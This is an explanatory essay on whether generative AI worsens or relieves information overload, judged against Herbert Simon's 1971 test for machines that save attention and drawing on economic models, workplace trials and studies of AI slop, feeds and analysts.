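# Generative AI and Herbert Simon's information-rich world

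## Simon's 1971 argument and his test for machines that save attention

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. The language models inside many of them can also read, rank and summarise what people have already written. The same software can therefore increase or reduce the amount people have to read, judge and check, and its overall effect is an open question. In 1971, when the new sources of abundant information were broadcast television and the photocopier, Herbert Simon worked out a way to ask that question about computers.

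Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence and won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on how organisations make decisions. He set out the argument in the lecture "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". The lecture and the discussion that followed it appear in *Computers, communications, and the public interest* (Greenberger, 1971), an edited record of symposia that Johns Hopkins University and the Brookings Institution held in Washington between September 1969 and May 1970. The lecture is therefore somewhat older than its usual date of 1971.

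In Simon's argument, attention is the limited time and mental effort a person can spend receiving and judging information. Information overload occurs when the information reaching a person requires more attention than they can give.

### Rabbits, lettuce and the price of a newspaper

Simon began with a story about rabbits. His neighbours had bought a pair for their daughter at Easter, and because one was male and the other female, the neighbourhood soon had a great many. He pointed out that whether a place is rich in rabbits depends on how much lettuce and grass there is for them to eat. When there are too many rabbits, there is too little lettuce, and somebody or something has to settle which rabbits get it. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that the economics blog Conversable Economist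 quotes along with the rabbit story.

People who repeat that line often drop the clause after it, about the need to allocate attention efficiently among all the sources that might consume it. That clause turns a complaint into a design problem. In *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, Caulfield sees Simon's main contribution as shifting the conversation from the supply of information to the scarcity of attention.

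The comparison with rabbits fails in one respect, because a shortage of readers limits the supply of memos only weakly. Rabbits that find no lettuce starve, and their numbers fall, but someone whose memo goes unread loses only the effort of writing it. As that effort shrinks, the limit becomes weaker still.

Simon held that information usually costs more to receive than to produce and transmit, because each recipient must spend time on it. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* cost them once they counted the time they spent reading it. A person who reads a newspaper for 40 minutes a day spends over 240 hours a year on it, which at almost any wage is worth far more than the subscription. Simon reported that the calculation usually caused his friends some alarm, though not enough for them to cancel. He added that the benefits perhaps still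 outweighed the costs.

Economists have since taken up the problem that people who send information use up the attention of those who receive it. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2025) review research from psychology and economics in *The Economics of Attention*. The promising directions they list for new work include the possible effects of AI and the "attentional externalities" that digital technology has introduced. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one whose action causes it.

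### The foreign ministry's printers

Simon tells a cautionary tale about a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind in printing incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry concluded that it had a communications crisis and replaced the teletypes with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the much larger volume.

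The ministry thought it was short of printing capacity when its officials were short of time to read, so the faster printers moved the queue from the machine room to the officials' desks. An engineer could still consider the purchase a complete success, since the printers met their specification. Simon was most concerned with this kind of error, in which improving one part of a system leaves the whole worse off because the designer has measured the wrong resource.

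Simon thought the error was cultural, because attitudes to information come from a "culture of poverty". His generation grew up on stories of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book and reading it by firelight, and most of them could not bring themselves to throw a bound volume in the wastebasket. He thought such habits made sense when scribes wrote on clay tablets and were at least tolerable in the age of the printing press, but were completely unsuited to a world of broadcasting and Xerox machines.

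### Listening more than speaking

Simon drew from this a test for any new computer or department that an organisation proposes to set up. The new unit will reduce the demand on everybody else's attention only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces" or, in his plainer terms, only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a consultant's essay that quotes the lecture with page numbers, places the test on page 42.

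Simon's test counts only absorbed information that was "previously received by others", so a machine can take in an enormous quantity of material and still fail if no person was reading it anyway. A service that scans ten thousand foreign news sites every night and sends a manager a one-page report absorbs far more than it produces. But if nobody in the firm used to read foreign news sites, the service saves no attention. It adds a page to the manager's daily reading, although that page may be well worth having.

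Simon called a system that passes his test an information condenser, meaning that its output takes less attention than the input it spares others from receiving. He said that designers usually start by considering what information a system will supply, and he called this "doing things backwards". He thought the crucial question was how much information the system will allow an organisation to withhold from the attention of its other parts. He applied this to the management information systems of his day, the software that gathers a firm's figures for its executives. He argued that they should rearrange the manager's surroundings so that receiving information took less of the manager's time, rather than aim to bring managers everything they needed to know.

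A system can save attention in two ways, which Simon set out on page 43. It can receive and store information that people would otherwise have had to receive, as a well-kept archive does, or a help desk that deals with routine complaints and passes on only the unusual ones. It can also transform or filter the input into output that demands "fewer hours of attention than the input", as the abstract of a long paper does, or a clerk who opens the post and throws most of it away.

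In its account of the attention economy, the Swiss bank UBS credits Simon with the idea of measuring attention by time. The attention a message takes is then the time its recipient spends on it, however much information it contains. By that measure, a dense page can take more attention than a breezy chapter, and a system that halves the number of words saves no attention if readers need twice as long over each one. Time is a crude measure, since an hour of hard judgement at the end of the day is not the same as an hour of skimming, but anyone with a clock can apply it.

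### What the discussants doubted

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the panel, agreed that attention was scarce but thought Simon's picture of it too simple. By Caulfield's account, Deutsch divided attention into a series of steps. A person has to recognise roughly what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it by asking what it resembles, decide on a response, carry it out, and learn from the result whether the response was right. Several of these steps depend on memory. People need earlier things to compare something with before they can judge what it resembles, so a system that discards too much may leave its users with summaries they cannot interpret. Deutsch applied this to Simon's readiness to drop much of what universities taught. He objected that social scientists used to interpret their abstractions using their knowledge of history, and that without enough of that knowledge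 many of the abstractions might lose their meaning.

Deutsch also raised a concern about safety. If everything reaches the top of an organisation through one filter, whatever that filter wrongly discards is lost to everyone above it, and no one can notice the error. His remedy was some redundancy, with several overlapping channels in a looser and less hierarchical network, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate a relevant fact. This conflicts directly with Simon's measure, because overlapping channels mean that people read some things twice. Deutsch was in effect arguing that an organisation should use some of the attention it saves to guard against missing something important. Simon's test does not settle how much attention to use this way, and the answer must depend on how often the filter errs and how much harm a missed item can do.

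The economist Martin Shubik considered how information overload affects the public. He said that an optimum information system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data. Full and detailed accounts do not protect the average stockholder, he argued, and "one can easily swindle the unwary" by giving them financial details and footnotes that they do not understand. He feared the same on a larger scale, with an uncomprehending public bombarded with detail about pollution, insecticides, irrigation schemes, riots and share prices. The ministry's printers overloaded its officials by accident, but the swindler in Shubik's example benefits from overload and uses the footnotes because the victim will not take the time to check them.

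Simon was more optimistic about ordinary people's defences. They had always lived among neighbours who told tall tales and people who could talk faster than anyone could refute them, and they had learned to listen patiently and find the hole in the argument the next day. His father had taught him a rule that gives people time to think: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Simon believed that this sort of common sense protects people at all levels of intelligence from the worst of their information environment. It is less clear how well the defence works against many salesmen, since each delay only moves the thinking to a later hour that may be just as busy. Caulfield, writing in 2018, thought that Simon trusted technology far too much, and that he was good at describing what systems should aim for but bad at predicting what they would do.

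### The test as arithmetic

Simon's test translates into a short sum. The formula and the figures here are an illustration and are not his. Suppose that a system condenses a set of documents for one reader. Let N be the number of those documents that the person would otherwise have read, t the minutes each would have taken, s the minutes spent on reading the summary, and v the minutes spent on checking it against the originals. Then

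net attention saved = N × t − s − v

A manager who reads 40 reports at 10 minutes each spends 400 minutes. If an AI system condenses them into a digest that takes 20 minutes to read, and the manager spends another 60 minutes checking the most important claims, the saving is 400 − 20 − 60 = 320 minutes, or more than five hours.

If the reports had instead sat unopened on a shared drive, the manager would have read none of them. N would then be zero, and the same digest would add 80 minutes to the week. The break-even point is eight of the forty reports, so the digest saves time only for a manager who would have read more than that. A demonstration of the software cannot show whether a manager will save time, because that depends on how many reports the manager used to read.

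Time spent checking can also eliminate the saving. In 60 minutes of checking, the manager spends a minute and a half on each report. If the digest is so unreliable that each report needs nine and a half minutes, checking takes 380 minutes and the saving is gone. A manager who skips the checking raises the saving to 380 minutes but accepts whatever errors the digest contains, which the formula does not count. Deutsch's redundancy could reduce the checking time. A second, independent digest takes another 20 minutes, but the manager can focus on the places where the two disagree. If that cuts the checking from 60 minutes to 30, the saving rises slightly, to 330 minutes. The gain depends on the two digests making different mistakes, and two summaries from the same model may well make the same ones.

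A sender can also use the AI to write. Suppose the sender spends one minute producing a memo that goes to 50 colleagues and takes each of them 10 minutes to read. Together they spend 500 minutes on it, but the sender, who decides whether it goes out, spends only one. Those 500 minutes may still be well spent, as with Simon's friends and their newspapers, but the sender has much less reason to consider whether the memo is necessary than when it took an hour to write.

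The manager's digest saves 320 minutes, but this one memo takes 500 to read, which leaves the organisation 180 minutes worse off. If each colleague instead reads a one-minute AI summary of the memo, they spend 50 minutes in total rather than 500, and a vendor could truthfully advertise a saving of 450 minutes. But the office still loses 50 minutes compared with a week in which nobody wrote the memo, even before counting any time spent checking the summaries. Any claim about time saved therefore depends on whether the baseline is the documents people now receive or the documents that would have existed without AI.

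The dispute over generative AI and information overload is largely about whether this sum is positive or negative across all the readers and senders in an organisation or a whole society. Pessimists expect it to be negative. They think that people will receive far more material because it is so easy to produce, some of it AI slop (content made with little effort that leaves the recipient with the work of judging it), and that checking will use up much of the attention that summaries save. Optimists expect it to be positive, because the same models can condense material before people read it, as Google's NotebookLM does when it answers questions about documents that a user supplies, and because people would otherwise have had to read much of that material themselves.

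## The case that generative AI worsens information overload

Simon noticed that a message usually takes more effort from its readers than from its sender. People who think generative AI makes overload worse start from this imbalance. They argue that the effort of writing, though often small, used to prevent a lot of material from being produced. AI has removed most of that effort, but a person still needs about as long as before to read and judge a page.

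### Defining AI slop, and arguing over the definition

Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, who teach law at Boston University, make this imbalance part of their definition of slop in their article *AI Slop*. In extracts reprinted in Solove's *What's AI Slop?* (2026), they define slop as any output of a generative system that takes little effort to produce, "asymmetrically burdens recipients" and tends to degrade the field it enters. Each criterion is a matter of degree, so a document can be more or less sloppy. The legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery describes the recipient's burden as reading the document twice, filling its gaps and correcting errors that the sender did not bother to catch.

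Silbey and Hartzog think slop degrades a field partly by flooding it, which makes the work people want harder to find. They think it also encourages shortcuts, introduces errors, and causes resentment among the people who have to deal with it.

Other writers define slop differently. The developer Simon Willison popularised the word in 2024 by comparing slop to spam. According to MINT Research's *AI Slop*, he meant only material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". By that definition, the same picture can be slop to a stranger who sees it in a feed but not to the person who requested it. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defines it by low quality and large quantity, regardless of whether the recipient asked for it.

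*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a meeting at Columbia University where 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy discussed what the word "slop" covers. They disagreed most persistently over definitions, and some doubted that the word should carry a judgement at all. Weedon and her co-authors worry that "slop" could change as "fake news" did, from a label for fabricated stories into a partisan weapon.

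The law professor Matthew Sag makes a more pointed objection in *The unwritten and the unread*. If slop is defined as output that tends to degrade a field, then it is bad by definition, and the definition is little help in deciding which uses of AI will do the damage. He uses Silbey and Hartzog's own example of automatic reports of earth tremors, which take no human effort to write and use up the time of whoever evaluates them, but don't count as slop because they can improve earth science. A reader apparently has to know whether an output is harmful before knowing whether it is slop.

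I think this is a fair criticism of the definition, but it only slightly weakens the argument about overload, which requires only that material takes little effort to produce and takes up recipients' time. Seismologists spend time on the tremor reports whether or not the reports turn out to be useful.

### Effort as a gate

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message that used to take some effort to send. They include comments on proposed regulations, freedom of information requests, grant proposals, insurance claims and recommendation letters. An agency could invite comments from the whole public because few people would spend an evening writing one. Although hardly anyone designed this effort as a filter, it limited how many messages arrived, and organisations set their staffing and deadlines accordingly.

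One of his entries concerns a Californian cybersecurity firm that cut the time for drafting a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. A salesperson who could write four an hour can now write 80, and every recipient still has to open the message to find out what it is. Narayanan grades his evidence and flags sources with something to sell, but some of the evidence doesn't measure the number of messages. He cites a finding that AI wrote 51 percent of spam by April 2025, but that share would be the same if spammers had replaced their old templates one for one and sent no more spam than before.

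The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* is a clearer case. In an article by Max Read that Solove also excerpts, its editor, Neil Clarke, says submissions began to climb in late 2022. Dozens were versions of one story, in which three scientists save a collapsing Earth. Clarke found the machine-written stories fairly easy to recognise, but he had to open thousands of submissions to find them. Within weeks the magazine was on course to receive as many generated stories as genuine ones, and in February 2023 he temporarily closed it to all submissions, including those from genuine authors.

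The effort of writing to an organisation was always a crude filter. It let through people with free time and fluent prose, and kept out some who had a good claim but could not write the letter. When generative AI removes that effort, organisations receive some messages they should have been receiving all along. This is fairer, but staff have no more time to read the messages.

### A model of crowding

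In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Catovic (2026) works out what happens to producers when entry becomes cheap and attention does not grow. He had software start-ups in mind, but the algebra also applies to newsletters and videos.

Let A be the total hours of attention available and B the number of producers. Let z stand for the pull of everything else, including the products people already use and the option of ignoring the new ones. If all the producers are equally attractive, each receives

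A / (B + z)

hours. Suppose a producer earns p dollars for each hour of attention and pays k dollars to enter the market. People keep entering as long as there is a profit to make, and they stop when p × A / (B + z) has fallen to k. Solving for B gives the number of producers at that point:

B* = pA/k − z

Each of them then receives k/p hours, which is just enough to cover the cost of entry.

Suppose attention has no rival uses (z = 0), A = 1,000,000 hours, and p = $0.10 an hour. If it costs $100 to enter, producers break even at 1,000 hours each, so the market supports 1,000 of them. If AI cuts the cost to $1, they break even at 10 hours each, and their number rises to 100,000. In both cases, producers make no profit and the public spends a million hours.

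Catovic considers the objection that AI could add to the supply of attention by evaluating products on people's behalf. He answers that new producers would absorb whatever attention it added. If the supply of attention, A, doubles to two million hours while entry still costs $1, the number of producers doubles to 200,000 and each still gets 10 hours.

All of this describes crowding among producers, but it doesn't prove that readers are worse off. No reader in the model is overloaded. People have a fixed total amount of attention and use all of it, and the model doesn't account separately for the time they take to choose. Catovic suggests that later work include search costs.

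Adding some rough numbers to the example suggests why they matter. Say the million hours belong to 10,000 people with 100 hours each, and that it takes six seconds to glance at a product and decide whether to look further. Glancing at all 1,000 products takes an hour and 40 minutes. Glancing at all 100,000 takes about 167 hours, more than anyone has. People in the second market must leave most of the choosing to rankings, recommendations or luck.

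Reliance of that kind may favour whatever is already popular. In a second version of the model, products that have attention attract more of it. With a moderately strong popularity effect, the top 1 percent of publishers in the model took 68.7 percent of downloads, compared with about 70 percent in Apple's App Store in 2025. Catovic chose the strength of the effect to fit the App Store figures, which cover only one year, so the match is weak evidence about what AI has changed. But it makes it plausible that a market can fill up with producers while most of the audience stays with a few.

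### What a cover letter used to prove

When writing takes little effort, each message can also become less informative. Employers used to learn from a letter tailored to the job that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared enough to spend half an hour answering it. Tailoring was an effort signal, a feature that was informative because it took effort to produce.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how this signal changed on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short remote jobs. On 19 April 2023 the site introduced, without notice, a button that wrote a cover letter to match the job post. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in PHP programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023.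 Cui and colleagues scored tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the post, giving extra weight to distinctive words.

Before the AI tool launched, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 17 percent more likely to win the job. Based on a comparison of workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most from access.

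Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning the employer opened a private conversation with the applicant, by 5.2 percent (from 7.37 percent of applications to about 7.75). Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive only, because it does not hold up under their checks on whether the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Narayanan's list gives the rise as 51 percent, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

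The effect on employers' judgement was much larger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers turned to work history instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22 percent.

Tailoring also counted for 35.8 percent less in letters written without the AI drafting button, compared with 69.8 percent less in letters written with it. Some of the workers who didn't use the button may have been using ChatGPT, but those who still tailored their letters by hand got less benefit from doing so. Sag sees the beginnings of a "market for lemons" in this kind of situation. The term comes from an economic theory of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad pay less for both, and sellers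 of good cars withdraw. Freelancer.com had not reached that point. Workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft won jobs more often, though they may have edited more when a job suited them.

The halving comes from comparing the whole market before and after the button's launch, with no unaffected market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The timing still suggests that AI writing of some kind played a part. The drop came in the first month after the launch and lasted, and it was steeper among employers who had hired on the site before (51.0 percent, against 28.5 percent for the rest).

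The study is narrower evidence of overload than people sometimes suggest. Freelancer.com limits how many applications a worker can send each month, which may be why Cui and colleagues saw no large rise in volume. They also found no change in how many jobs were filled or how much those jobs paid. Employers saw a score beside every name, so they could replace the weakened signal in almost no time. A university reading application essays, or a firm hiring school leavers, has much less other information to use. Newcomers lose out in either case because they have no history to show.

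### When the reports are worth reading

Slop is not required for any of this. Software security has produced a backlog made up largely of reports that someone ought to read.

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who review reports of flaws and write the repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to search for such flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the company had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Garrity adds in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) that Anthropic's total of findings had grown by 11,813 since 8 September, and the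 number marked as fixed by 15.

These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and many of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 patched flaws, including some whose maintainers never answered the report. That is still about eight reports for every patch, given 5,087 reports to 680 projects.

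A backlog forms before maintainers receive any reports. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October and had managed to review about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for everything, which left the checking to their maintainers.

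Anthropic also says that open-source projects used to receive mostly slop from language models and now receive high-quality bug reports. The improvement is uneven. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 Anthropic reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Better reports may also mean more work, because a genuine bug needs a repair, a test and a new release, while a maintainer can close a bogus report once its error is plain. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what the project calls an "avalanche".

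These reports save no attention by Simon's test, because nobody was reading about the flaws before. They may still be worth the time, as his newspapers perhaps were. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and attaches evidence the maintainer can follow before sending it. KIberblick says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80 percent of them have been fixed. The method is slow, which keeps the number of reports down.

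### Replies from the defenders of cheap production

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, rejects the idea that effort deserves protection. In the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *McGinnis* (2026), he argues that legal scholarship exists to improve the public's understanding of law, and that this purpose should determine how scholars use AI. Sag quotes his summary: "Unaided labor is a means, not the end." McGinnis would let scholars rely heavily on AI as long as they check the claims that matter, find out whose ideas they are building on and give credit, and can defend the judgements they publish.

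If scholars followed this rule, it would restore some of the lost friction, because a person takes longer to verify an article than a machine takes to draft one. But an editor cannot tell from a manuscript whether the author checked it. Polished prose, like a tailored cover letter, used to be some evidence of care.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) defend even the output that others call slop. They characterise it by its superficial competence, the little effort it takes compared with doing the work without AI, and its suitability for mass production, without settling whether it has value. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply. Everyone would gladly watch or read some things that do not exist because the audience is too small to pay for making them. AI lowers the cost enough to serve those tastes. They add that critics once dismissed kitsch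 in similar terms, and that some of it now has an honoured place in American culture.

Catovic's arithmetic is also consistent with the view of Kommers and colleagues. At an entry cost of $100, a product must attract 1,000 hours of attention to be worth making. At $1, it needs only ten hours, so a guide to an obscure hobby becomes worth producing. Whether the 99,000 producers who enter at the lower cost are a nuisance or a benefit depends on how different their products are. Catovic's basic model treats all products as equally attractive to everyone, while Kommers and colleagues assume that each suits someone in particular.

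In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) argue that the main example in the paper they are answering does not fit that paper's own definition of slop. A child generates a video of their father dancing in his underwear, which is a private joke for an audience of one, not mass-produced content. Nishal and colleagues also doubt that the demand for slop is authentic, since platforms design their products to keep people consuming, and they argue that slop in bulk crowds out human work.

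The child asked for the video of the dancing father, and it takes up no one else's time. But Kommers and colleagues also mention employees who turn out endless banal documents and scientists who publish a procession of incremental advances. These add to overload because they take up the time of colleagues and reviewers who didn't ask for them.

Sag accepts much of what McGinnis says about purpose but thinks he misses the problem of scale. McGinnis suggests that journals use AI to check sources and quotations and leave decisions about merit to human editors. Sag argues that institutions developed around a certain volume of work, and that a sudden increase can overwhelm them even if some of the new work is good. If a journal receives twice as many sound articles, for example, the same editors have twice as much to read.

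His own experience suggests that judging each paper is getting harder too. Of the 60 to 80 submissions he read last year for two academic roundtables, only one struck him as pure slop. But many others showed what he took to be signs of AI drafting, and he found it harder than before to spot an author who had not read the literature. His inbox has also filled with articulate, individual requests for 20 minutes of his time, which he has started using AI to sort.

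## The case that AI is the filter Simon hoped for

When Sag uses AI to sort the requests in his inbox, it reads them for him, which is what Simon wanted computers to do. Optimists expect this use of AI to matter more than its ability to produce text with little effort.

*Condensing The Iceberg*, by Steven Johnson, argues that Google's NotebookLM fits the description of an "information condenser" in Simon's lecture. Johnson writes popular non-fiction and works on NotebookLM, so he has a stake in the answer. The tool withholds most of a large body of material and condenses the rest into a briefing document, a list of questions and answers, or a podcast-style conversation, among other forms. The full sources stay in the app, and citations lead back to them, so a user can skim and then read deeper.

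Johnson has a higher opinion of smartphones than most people who write about attention. He thinks the phone is the best condenser yet because it gives people roughly the mix of world news, family news and work messages that they want. But he also thinks it keeps them at the surface, and he presents NotebookLM as a way to go deeper.

Johnson's best example concerns Simon's lecture. He had a typescript of it covered in handwritten edits, and he asked NotebookLM to list the most significant changes. It answered in ten seconds, and he estimates the work would have taken him at least an hour. But he admits that he probably wouldn't have looked into the edits at all without the tool. By Simon's test he saved nothing, though he learned something with very little effort.

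### Selecting, ranking, condensing, citing

Products vary, but a tool that answers questions about a set of documents does four jobs, and it can lose information at each one.

The software has to select material, and the user has already left some documents out by not uploading them. If the rest are too long to process together, the software typically cuts them into passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question. It may miss a relevant passage that is worded unexpectedly.

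Then it has to rank. Johnson says his team aims for "interestingness", but concedes that a clickbait headline can also make something sound interesting. That standard may favour a surprising claim over the dull qualification that limits it. Ranking can also interfere with selecting. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built feeds with a language model. When one prompt covered both jobs, the model gave high marks to posts on topics the user had ruled out, because the posts did well on other criteria. They split the work into a relevance filter and a separate quality rating.

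Summaries leave out detail by design. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a text passed along a chain of AI models shrank from about 195 words to about 50. It stayed on topic but lost details, which the models did not replace with generic filler. A single summary should lose less than a chain does, but office documents are often condensed several times, from report to digest to briefing.

The words left in a shortened text may also be harder to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares 496 pairs of human and AI texts and finds that the more a model shortened the original, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise (a correlation of −0.458 between the change in length and the change in time). Texts that were cut more also tended to have longer, rarer and more varied words. The reading times are predictions, not measurements. A summary can still save a lot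 of time. If it halves the length and each word takes a tenth longer to read, the reader spends 55 percent of the original time.

Citations let a reader check what a summary contains, but not what it leaves out. Someone could follow every link without learning that the summary omitted the decisive page. This is Deutsch's worry about a single filter, applied to one reader.

A summary also needs more checking if the model that wrote it is prone to making things up. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at questions they cannot answer correctly, and the rates vary widely between leading models. These are not error rates for summaries, because the test asks for facts from memory, whereas a summariser is given the document. Still, the variation makes it risky to judge every AI tool by experience with one model.

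### Feeds that follow instructions

NotebookLM works on documents the user has gathered, but most of what people see online reaches them through feeds. A typical feed algorithm fetches candidate posts, scores them largely by how likely the person is to click, like, share or keep watching, and adjusts the order for variety. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), who argue for using language models to improve public life online, object that clicks are a poor guide to what people would choose with better information and more self-control. For example, someone may click on posts that outrage them every day and still wish they saw fewer of them.

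They propose a language model agent that works from a written description of what the user wants, which the user can read and correct. The agent collects candidates from blogs, mailing lists and several social networks, judges their content against the description, and takes into account what it has shown recently. It needs no record of how millions of other people behave, so a small company, or eventually one person, could run it. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to stop them from browsing on users' behalf.

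Lazar and colleagues answer a long list of objections, some more convincingly than others. Running a language model over every candidate costs more than current methods, but they expect the cost to keep falling. They admit that no current model is immune to prompt injection, in which text planted on a page hijacks the agent, and a hijacked agent would hold a detailed profile of its owner. They say there is no easy solution to the objection that people may not want the work of instructing a recommender, and that designers will have to strike a balance. That objection matters a good deal in Simon's accounting, because giving instructions also takes attention.

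Popowski and colleagues tested how well people can describe the feed they want. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. An AI interviewer then questioned half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post, while the other half revised their descriptions using written guidance that covered similar ground. Each person compared a feed built from the first description with one built from the second. Among those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the new feed, 29 percent preferred the old one and 23 percent were neutral. Among those given written guidance, opinion split almost evenly. People apparently know what they like but don't foresee the choices a feed requires, such as how much sarcasm to allow in one devoted to light humour.

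The interviews did not significantly add to people's sense of effort or frustration, which partly answers the objection about burden. But the participants judged the feeds in one sitting, and people could easily spend longer on a feed that suits them better. *Compass* (2026) did track viewing time, in a video feed that filtered by users' stated wishes, but its two groups had only eight and seven people.

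### Time saved on email

Email is a better place to look for savings, because people have to deal with it whether or not they have a condenser. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise email chains, flag messages that need an answer and draft replies. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft. The team used software logs, which record how long people spend in each application but not what they write.

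Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A November 2025 revision of the paper estimates that workers who used Copilot saved about two hours a week, the figure that later work such as *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites. The May 2025 version estimates an average saving of 1.3 hours across everyone who received a licence, including people who hardly used it, and 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, among those who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. The estimates differ mainly because they average over different groups.

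Regular users replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they were not saving time by ignoring people. They also gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. Time in meetings did not change.

It is less clear how much of the saving came from reading. The logs count email as one continuous session until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening a message. Someone who handles email in fewer, denser blocks may therefore register less time, even if each message takes as long to read. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on the same experiment at an earlier stage, found that users spent half an hour less a week reading email. That is probably the safer figure for Simon's purposes. Drafting and better-organised days probably account for some of the rest.

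Other studies are weaker, and their results are mixed. Microsoft says that civil servants in a UK government trial reported saving more than 25 minutes a day. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, a 1,000-licence pilot at Britain's Department for Business and Trade in late 2024 found satisfied staff but no evidence of higher productivity. These findings are compatible if people kept the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found this pattern in a representative survey of Korean workers. AI cut working time by 3.8 percent, and workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. By Simon's test, AI succeeds if it gives people back their attention, even if output does not rise.

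The workplace-analytics firm ActivTrak found the reverse when it compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, reports that time on email rose by 104 percent and time on messaging by 145 percent. AI use was not randomly assigned, and people may have adopted it just as their jobs grew busier. Time rose by at least 27 percent in every category of work, which is hard to explain unless people also worked longer or the software recorded more of what they did. The Copilot trial deserves more weight because it compared similar workers over the same months.

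### When analysts had more to weigh

An inbox summary shortens messages that the user would have received anyway. Research tools also fetch new material, and the strongest evidence against the optimists is about one of these tools.

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied stockbrokers' analysts, who write reports on companies and forecast their earnings. In December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data, gave its subscribers an AI tool called Mercury at no extra cost. Analysts could use it to search FactSet's databases in ordinary language and generate charts automatically. Because analysts name their data suppliers, Xue and colleagues could compare reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the launch. Their sample had 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, with a report on three companies counted three times.

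Compared with the others, reports citing FactSet came to draw on 26 percent more sources, cover 24 percent more topics and use 21 percent more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate by 0.157 standard deviations, measured against other analysts' forecasts for the same company, and the reports prompted less trading.

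Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads lost little or no accuracy. The richer reports also contained more conflicting evidence about whether earnings would be higher or lower, and forecasts were worse where the evidence conflicted more.

The analysts seem to have had good enough information from Mercury but too little attention to weigh it. To test whether the information had worsened, Xue and colleagues gave a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, the signals from each report, the company's past results and recent forecasts by other analysts. They trained it on 70 percent of the sample, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Its forecasts were slightly better than the analysts'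 on average, and they did not get worse for FactSet reports after the launch, even where analysts had been busiest. The signals in the reports also predicted later earnings as well as before. Haste seems an unlikely cause of the analysts' less accurate forecasts too, since the fastest reports showed no extra loss of accuracy.

The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues observed citations of FactSet, not use of Mercury. An analyst could cite FactSet without using its AI, or cite Bloomberg after using ChatGPT. These errors would probably make the measured effect too small. Analysts also choose their suppliers, and the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the two groups may have changed in ways the statistics do not capture. Rerunning the comparison with FactSet's competitors produced no similar shift, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation.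 The random forest is also flawed because it could learn from later years when predicting earlier ones.

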